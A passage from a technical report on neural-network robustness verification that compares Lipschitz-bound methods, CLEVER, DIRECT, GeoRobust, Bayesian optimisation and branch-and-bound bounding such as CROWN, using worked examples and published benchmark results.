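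Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove that if no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their theorem applies when distance is measured by the largest change to any one input or by the sum of all the changes.

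These results are for the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact Lipschitz constants for small networks with a program called LipMIP. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. It then expresses the scores and their gradient as linear constraints, and a solver searches for the steepest gradient. This can take exponential time, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

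### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method for fully connected networks. The method uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further.

The ramp shows how this works. Let Δ be a change in x, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. Then p(Δ − p) ≥ 0 and q(Δ − q) ≥ 0. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

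Δ² − (p − q)² = (Δ − p − q)² + 2p(Δ − p) + 2q(Δ − q)

No term on the right can be negative, so the change in the ramp, p − q, is never larger than Δ. This proves K = 1, which is exact. LipSDP automates the argument. It weights each unit's inequality (here by 2) and uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the weights that prove the smallest K.

The method has three variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight per unit, and LipSDP-Layer saves time by using one per layer. LipSDP-Network adds inequalities for pairs of units. The paper presents it as the most accurate variant, but the lemma behind the pair inequalities is false. For the ramp, the lemma would require −(p − q)² ≥ 0, meaning that both units always change by the same amount. But when x goes from 0 to 1, the first unit changes by 1 and the second by 0. With this inequality, the program can certify any K above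 zero as a Lipschitz bound, even though the function has slope 1. The other two variants do not use the pair inequalities, and their bounds are valid.

LipSDP is slow on wide networks. For one hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 8. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a network with 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but they split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back the compounding error of the layer product.

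Its bounds are for the Euclidean distance. If the search limits the largest change to any one pixel, the tester has to multiply K by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

### Bounds for a small region

The layer product and LipSDP give a K that is valid for every input, but the search only needs a K that holds on X, or on the box it is examining. In the one-dimensional example, the slope on the left half of the interval never exceeds 1. A query at x = 0.25 returns 0.25, which gives a lower bound of 0 for that half with K = 1 and −0.5 with K = 3.

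Many ReLUs in a real network never switch between on and off when the input stays close to one image. FastLip, one of the methods that Jordan and Dimakis tested, works out the range of each unit's input over X. A unit that cannot switch has a fixed slope of 0 or 1, and FastLip lets every other unit have any slope from 0 to 1. LipLP is a version of LipMIP that lets the on-off variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier to solve.

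Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors of these methods against LipMIP's exact answers. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The other networks had ten inputs, each between 0 and 1.

| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of randomly sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
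| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

FastLip and LipLP did well on the digits, where X was small, and badly on the ten-input networks, where X was the whole unit cube and more units could switch. LipSDP is at a disadvantage on small regions because it does not use the region, and part of its error comes from converting the Euclidean distance. A search that splits X into smaller and smaller boxes therefore benefits from recomputing a local bound as it goes. All these networks were tiny, and Jordan and Dimakis did not expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers.

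### Estimating K from the steepest observed slope

A tester with black-box access has no weights from which to derive a K. DeepGO and its successor DeepAgn estimate it from the queries already made:

K = η × (steepest slope between neighbouring queries), with η > 1

Suppose that the search queries the one-dimensional example at x = 0 and x = 1. The margins are 0.4 and 0.2, so the observed slope is 0.2. With η = 1.5, K is 0.3. The lowest point between the two Vs then has height

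(0.4 + 0.2)/2 − 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15

This is positive, so the search classifies the network as safe after two queries, although the true minimum is −0.1. The gap appears to be only 0.05, the tolerance used in DeepGO's tests on digits, so a search for the minimum itself would also stop here.

If the search continued, its next query would be at x = 0.833, where the margin is 0.1. The steepest observed slope would rise to 0.6 and K to 0.9, and the lower bound would fall from 0.15 to −0.125. Zhang and colleagues say DeepAgn's bounds improve strictly throughout the run, but this cannot be true of a lower bound that falls when K is corrected.

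Ruan and colleagues say that updating K in this way "does not compromise the convergence". They argue that the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest true slope as the number of queries goes to infinity, so η times the observed slope eventually exceeds the smallest valid K. Even if this were right, it would not cover a search that stops after two queries.

The limit can also fail, because it relies on the same mistaken assumption as DeepGO's convergence proof, that the queries eventually fill the interval. If the margin is f(x) = x, for x between 0 and 1, every observed slope is 1 and K stays at η. The search eventually stops querying some interval away from zero. Adding a narrow, deep dip to f there, between two queries, would leave every queried margin and K unchanged, so the search would miss it however large η was.

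*On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) showed this long before DeepGO. It describes a class of one-variable functions on which such a rule misses the global optimum, however large the multiple. The same failure can occur in the one-dimensional example if the search is restricted to inputs between 0.2 and 1. The margin is 0.2 at both ends, so the observed slope and K are both zero. Unless the program sets a minimum value for K, the search stops at once and reports a minimum of 0.2.

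DeepGO and DeepAgn are therefore complete only when the tester supplies a proven K.

### Estimating K while sampling at random

AdaLIPO, a method that Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, introduced, also estimates K from observed slopes but keeps querying regions that the estimate would rule out. Written for minimisation, each step works as follows:

1. With probability p, query a uniformly random input.
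2. Otherwise, use the current K to find the inputs whose margin could still be as low as the lowest found so far, and query one of them at random.
3. Compute the steepest slope between any two queries, and round it up to the next value on a fixed list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The random queries in step 1 become dense, so the lowest margin found converges to f* whatever errors the estimate causes. Rounding up in step 3 matters because observed slopes may approach the steepest true slope without ever reaching it, but the rounded value can be valid after a finite number of queries.

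Malherbe and Vayatis bound the probability of this. Let Γ be the probability that the slope between two random inputs is steeper than the largest value on the list that is too small to be valid. After t random queries, the estimate is valid with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2)

for even t. In the one-dimensional example, the smallest valid value on the list above is 4, so Γ is the probability of a slope steeper than 2. This is 11.2%, and 52 random queries are enough for 95% confidence. Computing Γ took the formula for f, which a tester with black-box access does not have, and a narrow hole can make Γ as small as one likes.

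Estimating K this way becomes much harder with many inputs. Two random points in a 784-dimensional unit cube are typically about 11 apart, and a slope measured over that distance averages out the steep places. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the probability of observing a slope close to the maximum shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

AdaLIPO also has proven rates of convergence. With probability 1 − δ, the lowest of n margins exceeds f* by at most a constant times (ln(3/δ)/n)^(1/d). If the margin has a single lowest point and rises from it at least in proportion to distance, the error shrinks almost exponentially with n. But the constants in both results depend on Γ and the true K, so the tester can't compute them. The rates therefore give no certified lower bound, and AdaLIPO is only asymptotically complete.

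The limits on search without global information apply here too, so no other method could certify a lower bound without outside information about K.

### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates a local Lipschitz constant K for networks that were too large for the methods then available to prove a bound. It samples inputs around an image in batches, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each input and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits these maxima with a distribution from extreme-value theory that has a finite upper end, and uses that end as its estimate of K. Dividing the image's margin by K gives an estimate of how far the image can change without changing its classification.

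CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant and does not prove a bound on it, although Zhang and colleagues list it among verification tools. In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, its estimate for the digit networks was 37% too low, which makes the estimated safe distance 59% larger than the one calculated from the exact constant.

Ian Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Gradient masking means a network's gradients are uninformative even though counterexamples exist nearby. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a few levels, its margin becomes a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then estimates that K is zero, and therefore that the image is safe from perturbations of any size.

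A true staircase has jumps and therefore no K, but a continuous function can mislead CLEVER in the same way. Suppose the margin falls by 0.1 at each step, the steps are 0.1 apart, and each fall is only 0.0001 wide. The steepest slope is 1,000, but it occurs on only 0.1% of the interval, so the gradients at 100 random points are all zero about 90% of the time.

CLEVER's developers replied later in 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, where they handle masking by replacing the gradient of a step such as rounding with the gradient of a smooth substitute. The substitution helps when the tester has white-box access and knows which step masks the gradient. However, it does not answer Goodfellow's more general objection, because the samples can still miss the steepest part of the margin.

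### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Their central operation is dot-product self-attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights are the softmax of the dot products between that token's vector and the others.

This operation has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. Take three tokens represented by single numbers, 0, t and −t, and leave out the learned weights. All the dot products with the first token are zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. A small change in the first token changes the average directly and also shifts the weights towards t or −t. Together, these effects give a slope of

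1/3 + 2t²/3

This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single K is valid for every t.

If all the tokens stay between −R and R, a finite K exists, but it can grow with R². A box of pixel values is bounded, so a network has a finite K over it even if the network uses attention. Most transformers also keep attention's inputs bounded by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size first. But the rescaling divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so it magnifies small changes when the entries are nearly equal. Designers add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero. With a common choice, 10^−5, the rescaling can still magnify small changes by a factor of about 316.

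*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and proves that a suitable version is Lipschitz even on unbounded inputs. In the three-token example, distant tokens then get almost no weight, and the slope at t = 10 is about 1 instead of 67. A tester can't make this change to an existing model without altering what it computes.

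Even when every layer has a finite K, multiplying the layers' constants soon gives a number too large to use. If each of 24 layers contributed a factor of 10, the product would be 10^24.

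## Search without a known constant by DIRECT and Bayesian optimisation

A tester without a proven K can use a search that does not need one. DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", considers every possible K at once. Bayesian optimisation replaces K with a statistical model of the margin.

### How DIRECT works

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman introduced DIRECT in 1993. Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, review the method and its later variants. With one input, it runs as follows:

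1. Query the centre of X, which is the first box.
2. Cut the box into three equal parts. The old centre is also the centre of the middle part, so this takes only two new queries.
3. Find every box that could hold the minimum for some value of K.
4. Cut each of these boxes in three, query the new centres, and return to step 3.

Step 3 uses the usual Lipschitz bound. The margin inside a box with centre c and half-width d is at least f(c) − Kd. DIRECT selects a box if, for some positive K, its bound is the lowest of all the boxes and is at least τ|u| below u, the lowest margin found so far. Here τ is a small number such as 0.0001. The τ|u| condition stops the search from using queries on boxes too small to offer a real improvement.

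A small K favours boxes with low margins at their centres, and a large K favours big boxes that the search has hardly explored. Since DIRECT tries every K, each round usually selects boxes of both kinds. Among boxes of equal size, only the one with the lowest margin at its centre can be selected.

On the one-dimensional example, the search goes like this:

| Round | Centres of the boxes cut | Queries so far | Lowest margin |
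|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.167 and 0.944 | 9 | −0.078 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.907 | 13 | −0.085 |
| 5 | 0.833 and 0.895 | 17 | −0.098 |

The third round finds a counterexample at x = 0.907, with a margin of −0.078. In the fourth round, DIRECT skips the box centred on 0.833, although its margin of 0.1 is the lowest among boxes of its size. Its lower bound is higher than that of the smaller box at 0.907 whenever K is less than 4.8, and higher than that of the larger box at 0.5 whenever K is more than 3.6, so no value of K makes it the best choice.

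With several inputs, DIRECT cuts a box only along its longest sides. It queries two points along each of these sides, one in each direction from the centre, so a cube with n dimensions takes 2n new queries. It cuts first along the side where it found the lowest margin. This leaves the best new points in the largest pieces, which makes the search more likely to return to them.

Jones and Martins report that DIRECT usually performs well with up to six inputs. It often finds the basin of the global minimum quickly but then takes a long time to locate the minimum accurately.

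DIRECT's choice of boxes depends on the level of the margin as well as its shape. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) warns that adding a constant to the function can change DIRECT's performance significantly. The cause is the term τ|u|. Adding 2,000 to every margin in the example would leave the location of the minimum unchanged, but the search would then require a possible improvement of 0.2 before selecting a box. In the third round, the box at 0.944 can give an improvement of at most 0.1, so DIRECT would skip it and not yet find the counterexample's location.

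### Why DIRECT converges but certifies nothing

DIRECT eventually cuts every box it creates, because it cuts at least one of the largest boxes in every round. If K is large enough, the largest box with the lowest margin at its centre has the lowest bound of all the boxes and also meets the second condition, so DIRECT cuts it.

The pieces are always smaller than the box they came from, so no new boxes of the largest size appear. There are finitely many boxes of that size, so after enough rounds they have all been divided. The same then happens to the next size down. Side lengths are powers of one third, so only finitely many sizes lie above any given limit, and the largest size must shrink to zero. Every input is then arbitrarily close to the centre of some box, so the queries become dense. *Lipschitz-inspired HALRECT Algorithm for Derivative-free Global Optimization* (2022) uses the same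 argument for a related method.

If the margin is continuous, then u_k → f*, so DIRECT is asymptotically complete. As the section on gradient attacks showed, any method that relies on continuity alone needs this dense sampling.

A certified lower bound needs a K that is valid for the margin in question, and DIRECT does not fix one. A tester who knew that K = 3 in the example could compute f(c) − 3d for each box after 17 queries. The lowest of these bounds is −0.104, which leaves a gap of 0.006, slightly smaller than the 0.009 that the method of Entesari and colleagues reached with the same number of queries. Without K, the same 17 margins are compatible with an arbitrarily low minimum. The queries in the left half of the interval are 0.11 apart, so a deep dip in the margin almost that wide could lie between two of them without changing the run. For comparison, the true range of counterexamples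 is 0.067 wide.

Malherbe and Vayatis prove that no other search method without a valid K escapes this problem.

### GeoRobust: searching over rotation, scale and shift

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies DIRECT to image classifiers with a program called GeoRobust. The program searches for the combination of rotation, scaling and shift that lowers the margin most. This search has only four inputs (rotation angle, scale factor, and horizontal and vertical shift), compared with the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

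Searching over pixel values would also be a poor way to test a network on rotated images. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many of its pixels greatly, so a box of pixel values that contains all the rotated copies would also contain a huge number of unrelated images.

Wang and colleagues prove that the transformed image is a Lipschitz function of the four inputs when the program fills in pixel values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If the network is also Lipschitz, so is the margin. But their bound on how fast one pixel can change with the scale factor is the image's width plus its height, or 448 for this image size. Multiplying that by a bound for the whole network would give a K far too large to use, which is a good reason to choose DIRECT.

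GeoRobust can select more boxes per round than DIRECT, because a graphics processor can run a batch of images in little more time than a single image. DIRECT takes only the best box of each size, while GeoRobust takes up to α boxes of each size, in order of score. A box's score is the largest K at which it beats all larger boxes, minus the smallest K at which it beats all smaller ones. A positive score means that the box beats boxes of all other sizes at some K. With α = 1, GeoRobust selects boxes much as DIRECT does.

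The program also stops cutting a side after D cuts. With n inputs, this limits the search to

3^(nD)

queries, the number of points in a full grid. For n = 4 and D = 5, that is about 3.5 billion. The cap on depth makes the search finite but also ends the convergence. Even a search that used every permitted query could miss f* by up to K/(2 × 3^D), with distance measured by the largest change to any one input after each range has been scaled to length 1.

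For the number of rounds, Wang and colleagues prove a bound. After T rounds,

u − f* < K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

so reaching a tolerance ε takes at most on the order of (K/ε)^n rounds. The proof counts how many rounds it can take to eliminate all boxes of a given size. *Every Call is Precious* (2025), a paper on optimisation with an unknown Lipschitz constant, states that no such upper bounds are known for DIRECT, but this counting argument supplies one for a close variant.

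The theorem guarantees little after a short run. GeoRobust's tests on ImageNet ran for at most 150 rounds. With four inputs, the bound is then about 0.29K, where K is the most that the margin could change across the whole search space. Reducing the bound to 0.01K would take up to 100 million rounds. The tester also does not know K, so they cannot use the bound to decide when to stop.

### GeoRobust's results

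The first tests used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and applied one transformation at a time. GeoRobust classified 98.2% of the MNIST images as safe for rotations of up to 50 degrees, and 66.4% of the CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. A grid search with 2,000 queries gave the same percentages.

This agreement does not show whether GeoRobust's choice of boxes works. The search had one input and D = 5, so its ceiling was 3^5 = 243 queries, and Wang and colleagues report an average of 244. GeoRobust was in effect evaluating a complete grid of its own, which is a sound way to search one input.

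The tests on a ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier, are more informative. The search could vary all four inputs at once, rotating an image by up to 20 degrees, changing its scale by up to 10%, and shifting it by up to 22.4 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The network classified 74% of the unaltered images correctly. Lower accuracy under attack means that the search found more counterexamples.

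| Search | Images still classified correctly | Queries per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust | 46% | 1,295 | 4.5 s |
| Random | 49% | 8,000 | 19.1 s |
| Grid | 46% | 100,000 | 251.3 s |

GeoRobust matched the grid using about 1/77 as many queries. This is good evidence that its search is efficient, although a grid of 100,000 points has fewer than 18 values per input and may miss the worst case.

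Wang and colleagues then tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same transformations. The table lists five of the classifiers. The last column shows the number of images for which the program's estimated lower bound was positive.

| Classifier | Weights | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Counted as verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
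| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large ViT | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| BEiT | 65 million | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The number of weights affects the search only through the time each query takes, so even the largest network took under 11 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues find that networks with more weights tend to be more robust, but the trend is loose. The smaller BEiT did better than the Large ViT, which has more than four times as many weights.

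The failures in this table are certain because each one comes with a transformation that the tester can check, but the "verified" figures depend on the lower bound.

### The "anytime" lower bound is an estimate

GeoRobust reports a lower bound whenever it stops. It takes the steepest slope observed so far, K̂, and the box with the lowest margin, and computes

u − K̂ × (half the sum of that box's side lengths)

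Wang and colleagues describe this as an anytime verification method, and they count an image as verified if the bound is positive. The bound can be too high because the observed slope may be smaller than the true one, as the previous section showed for DeepGO. It can also be too high because the formula covers only one box, and the minimum may lie in another. The paper acknowledges that the bound holds as long as the chosen box contains the global minimum, but finding that box is most of the search.

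Both problems appear when the one-dimensional example is restricted to inputs from 0 to 0.9. The minimum is still −0.1, at the right-hand end. The first three queries, at 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75, return 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35. The steepest observed slope is 0.67 and the best box is the left one, with half-width 0.15. The formula gives

0.25 − 0.67 × 0.15 = 0.15

which is positive, so the network would count as verified. Two more queries raise the estimate to 0.20. Only the third round, which queries x = 0.85, finds the steep slope and brings the estimate down to −0.1.

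Even with the correct K of 3, the formula gives an invalid lower bound. After five queries, the best box has half-width 0.05, so the formula gives 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which is above the true minimum. The formula uses only the best box, but the box centred on 0.75 has a lower bound of 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10. A certified bound has to take the lowest value over all the boxes and use a proven K.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) obtains proven Lipschitz constants for a narrower problem, bounding how each pixel's value varies with the transformation. These constants depend only on the transformation and the interpolation, not on the network, and can be derived analytically. Bounding the network's output for the resulting pixels is a separate problem that needs white-box methods.

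### Twenty-four inputs and 2,500 queries

*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to driving. A bird's-eye-view detector combines the images from a car's six cameras into a map of the objects around the car. The search can alter each image separately, using two variables for motion blur, three for colour, or four for scale and shift, which gives 12, 18 or 24 variables across the six cameras.

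The search maximises the total distance between the real objects and the detections matched to them, with a cap for objects that the detector misses. Average precision, the usual score, is hard to optimise because it jumps when a detection crosses a distance threshold. The total distance is smoother but can still jump, for example when the detector's predicted class for an object changes and a detection is no longer matched. The convergence theorem assumes a Lipschitz function, so this objective does not fully meet its condition.

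The study's search method, SimpleDIRECT, ranks boxes by the value at the centre plus an estimate of the possible improvement, based on slopes observed nearby. Each round, it splits the best few boxes and always includes one of the largest, so the convergence argument still holds.

The paper repeats the bound of order (K/ε)^n rounds. With 24 inputs, that is far more rounds than any query budget allows. The search would need 3^23 cuts, or about 94 billion, just to ensure that no box still spans the full range of any input. The benchmark allowed 2,500 queries per frame, and the first cut used 48.

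The search worked very well for falsification. One of the ten detectors in the benchmark, BEVDet, fell to zero precision under all three kinds of change, although it had resisted random corruptions in earlier work. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues optimised the changes on only 300 of 6,019 frames and reused them on the frames that followed. Optimised colour changes cut the average precision of PolarFormer, the most robust detector in the benchmark, from 0.500 to 0.019, while random colour changes reduced it only to 0.460.

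More recently, *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) used DIRECT to search the unknown parameters of probabilistic models. One of its examples, a cloud service, has two parameters, which is well within the range where DIRECT performs best.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation starts from a probability distribution over possible margin functions and updates it after every query. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the margins at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A formula called the kernel, k(x, y), sets how strongly the margins at two inputs are related. A common kernel, the squared exponential, is

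k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the relation fades with distance.

After some queries, the model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the margin at every input. The GP-UCB method, adapted to minimisation, makes its next query where

μ(x) − √β × s(x)

is lowest. The number β controls how much weight uncertainty gets. Low means attract queries to promising inputs, and high standard deviations attract them to unexplored ones.

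In the one-dimensional example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, with ℓ = 0.2 and √β = 2. A first query at 0.5 returns 0.5. At x = 0.6, close to the query, the model then has a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the formula gives −0.50. At either end of the interval, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the formula gives −1.98. The next query therefore goes to one of the ends.

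### The regret bound for GP-UCB

Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2010). It concerns regret, the total amount by which the queried margins exceed the minimum:

R_T = (f(x_1) − f*) + … + (f(x_T) − f*)

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T)

Here C depends only on the noise in the queries, and γ_T is the most information that T queries could provide about the function under the chosen kernel. The lowest margin cannot exceed the average, so

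u_T − f* ≤ √(C β_T γ_T / T)

The main step of the proof assumes that β is large enough for the true margin to lie within √β standard deviations of the mean at every input. At the worst input, the lower bound μ − √β s is then at most f*. Each query minimises this bound over the inputs, so the bound is also at most f* at the queried input. The true margin there exceeds the bound by at most 2√β s, so the query's regret is at most 2√β s. The standard deviations at the queried inputs must fall as information accumulates.

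By the same argument, the minimum of μ − √β s over all of X is a lower bound on f* with probability at least 1 − δ. This is more than DIRECT offers, but it depends entirely on the model being right.

The theorem assumes either that the margin is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, or that it belongs to a space of functions defined by the kernel and has a norm of at most B in that space. In the second case, B takes the place of K, and the tester has to supply it. The squared exponential kernel describes infinitely smooth functions. A ReLU network's margin has kinks, so it satisfies neither condition with this kernel. Rougher kernels allow kinks but give weaker bounds.

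In practice, programs often fit the kernel's length scale and variance to the queries already made, a case the theorem does not cover. This can fail in the same way as estimating K from observed slopes. If the program also fits the mean and the first two queries return the same margin, the best-fitting variance is zero, and the model predicts that margin everywhere with zero uncertainty.

The value of β that the theorem requires is also larger than many users would choose. For a grid of a million inputs, it is

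β_T = 2 ln(10^6 × T²π²/(6δ))

With T = 100 and δ = 0.05, √β is about 7.3, so the lower bound lies 7.3 standard deviations below the mean.

The bound gets much worse with more inputs. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows as (ln T)^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs. If we set every constant to one and ignore β, the bound on u_T − f* falls to 0.1 after about 8,100 queries with one input, 280 million with four and 2.5 × 10^20 with ten. Real searches may need far fewer queries, but the guarantee is of little practical use beyond a few inputs.

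Bayesian optimisation is subject to the worst-case limit on query methods when a function is known only to be Lipschitz, so faster rates require stronger assumptions about the margin.

### Bayesian optimisation against DIRECT

The bird's-eye-view study compared the two methods directly. Its Bayesian optimiser chose queries by expected improvement, which is the model's predicted average gain over the best result so far. The GP-UCB theorem does not cover this rule. Each search used at most 2,000 queries per frame on five frames. The table gives the average number of objects that one detector, PETR with a ResNet50, still matched correctly. Without any changes, it matched 38.4.

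| Search | Colour (18 inputs) | Scale and shift (24 inputs) | Motion blur (12 inputs) | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 8.2 min |
| DIRECT | 24.0 | 13.8 | 22.4 | 9.5 min |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 9.6 min |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 | 55.1 min |

Bayesian optimisation did best on colour, and one of the DIRECT methods did best on the other two. The pattern was the same for a second version of the detector. Results from five frames and two versions of a single detector are weak evidence for preferring either method in general.

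Although both methods have a convergence theory, these results show that the searches had not converged. On colour, Bayesian optimisation reached a total distance of 48.5 and DIRECT only 45.9, so DIRECT was still short of the maximum when its queries ran out. On scale and shift, Bayesian optimisation reached 54.1 and missed a worse input that DIRECT found at 56.9.

The difference in run time comes from fitting the Gaussian process, which by standard methods takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries. Random search took about a quarter of a second per query, so an extra 46 minutes of model fitting added a lot to the run time. If each query took ten seconds, 2,000 of them would take five and a half hours, and the same 46 minutes would matter much less. The work of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues is closer to this second case. They use Bayesian optimisation to find dangerous manoeuvres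 against cruise control, and each query requires a traffic simulation.

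## Branch and bound on the network itself

DIRECT and Bayesian optimisation use only the margins at the inputs they query, so neither can rule out a narrow, deep dip between two queries. But the network's weights determine the formula for the margin, and a program can use this formula to bound the margin over a whole region of inputs.

On a large region the bound is usually too low to prove anything. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region. Entesari and colleagues took their bounds from a Lipschitz constant, but here they come from the network's formula:

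1. Compute a certified lower bound on the margin over the region.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the region, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network at a promising input, usually the one where the bounding formula is lowest. If the margin there is negative, stop, because the network is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and return to step 1 with each part.

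If the search discards every region, the property holds on all of X. A small network shows the loop at work:

f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

This equals 1.2 − |x|, so the minimum is 0.2, at both ends. The simplest way to bound it is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent. Both depend on the same x, so they cannot both equal 1.

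Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem. On the right half, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. The left half gives the same bound. The search discards both halves, having proved the network safe on every input in the interval after computing three bounds.

### Tighter bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

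ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

because the right-hand side is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, the lines for the two ReLUs are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.2 without any splitting.

Linear bounds can still be too low. Add 0.2 to the ramp from the discussion of Lipschitz constants:

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2

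The true minimum margin is 0.2. The line (x + 1)/3 bounds ReLU(x − 1) from above, so at x = 0 the bounds allow a margin as low as 0.2 − 1/3 ≈ −0.13. A single split at x = 0, where the first ReLU switches on, removes this error. For negative x, both units are off and the margin is exactly 0.2. For positive x, the first unit equals x and the second is at most x/2, so the margin is at least 0.2 + x/2.

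CROWN, a widely used bounding method, works backwards from the margin to the input and replaces each ReLU with a line above or below it. The result is a lower bound of the form a·x + c. If every input may move by up to δ from x_0, the lowest value of this expression is

a·x_0 + c − δ(|a_1| + … + |a_d|)

which takes only arithmetic to compute. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to raise the bound.

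β-CROWN adds the information gained from splits. Suppose a split restricts the region to inputs where some unit's input z is at least zero. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βz can only lower the margin on that region, so a lower bound on f − βz is also a lower bound on f there. In the ramp example, the bound for positive x was 0.2 + x/2. Minimised over the original interval, it falls to −0.3 at x = −1, which is outside the region. With β = 1/2, the term x/2 cancels and the bound is 0.2.

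With one input, the program could shorten the interval. The inputs that switch on a unit deep in the network rarely form a box, but β-CROWN can still use the condition that the unit is on. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can improve β by gradient steps and stop at any time. Li and colleagues also value the method because a graphics processor can bound many regions at once.

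### Splitting ReLUs and splitting inputs

A ReLU is undecided on a region if its input can be either positive or negative there. Splitting on an undecided ReLU creates one region where the unit is on and another where it is off. The unit is linear in both, so its bounding error disappears.

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) prove that this search always ends. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the search has fixed each one as active or inactive, the margin is linear on the region and a linear program finds its exact minimum. With exact arithmetic, this settles even the case where f* is zero.

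With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^k cases. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, counted the undecided ReLUs in two copies of a digit classifier with 2,068 ReLUs between them. When an eighth of the input values could vary, an average of 17 ReLUs were undecided, which allows up to about 130,000 cases. When all the input values could vary, the average was 406, which allows up to about 10^122.

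Most searches end long before that, because the lower bound often becomes positive after a few splits and many combinations cannot occur. In the report's main one-dimensional example, the six ReLUs have 64 on/off combinations, but only four occur for inputs between 0 and 1.

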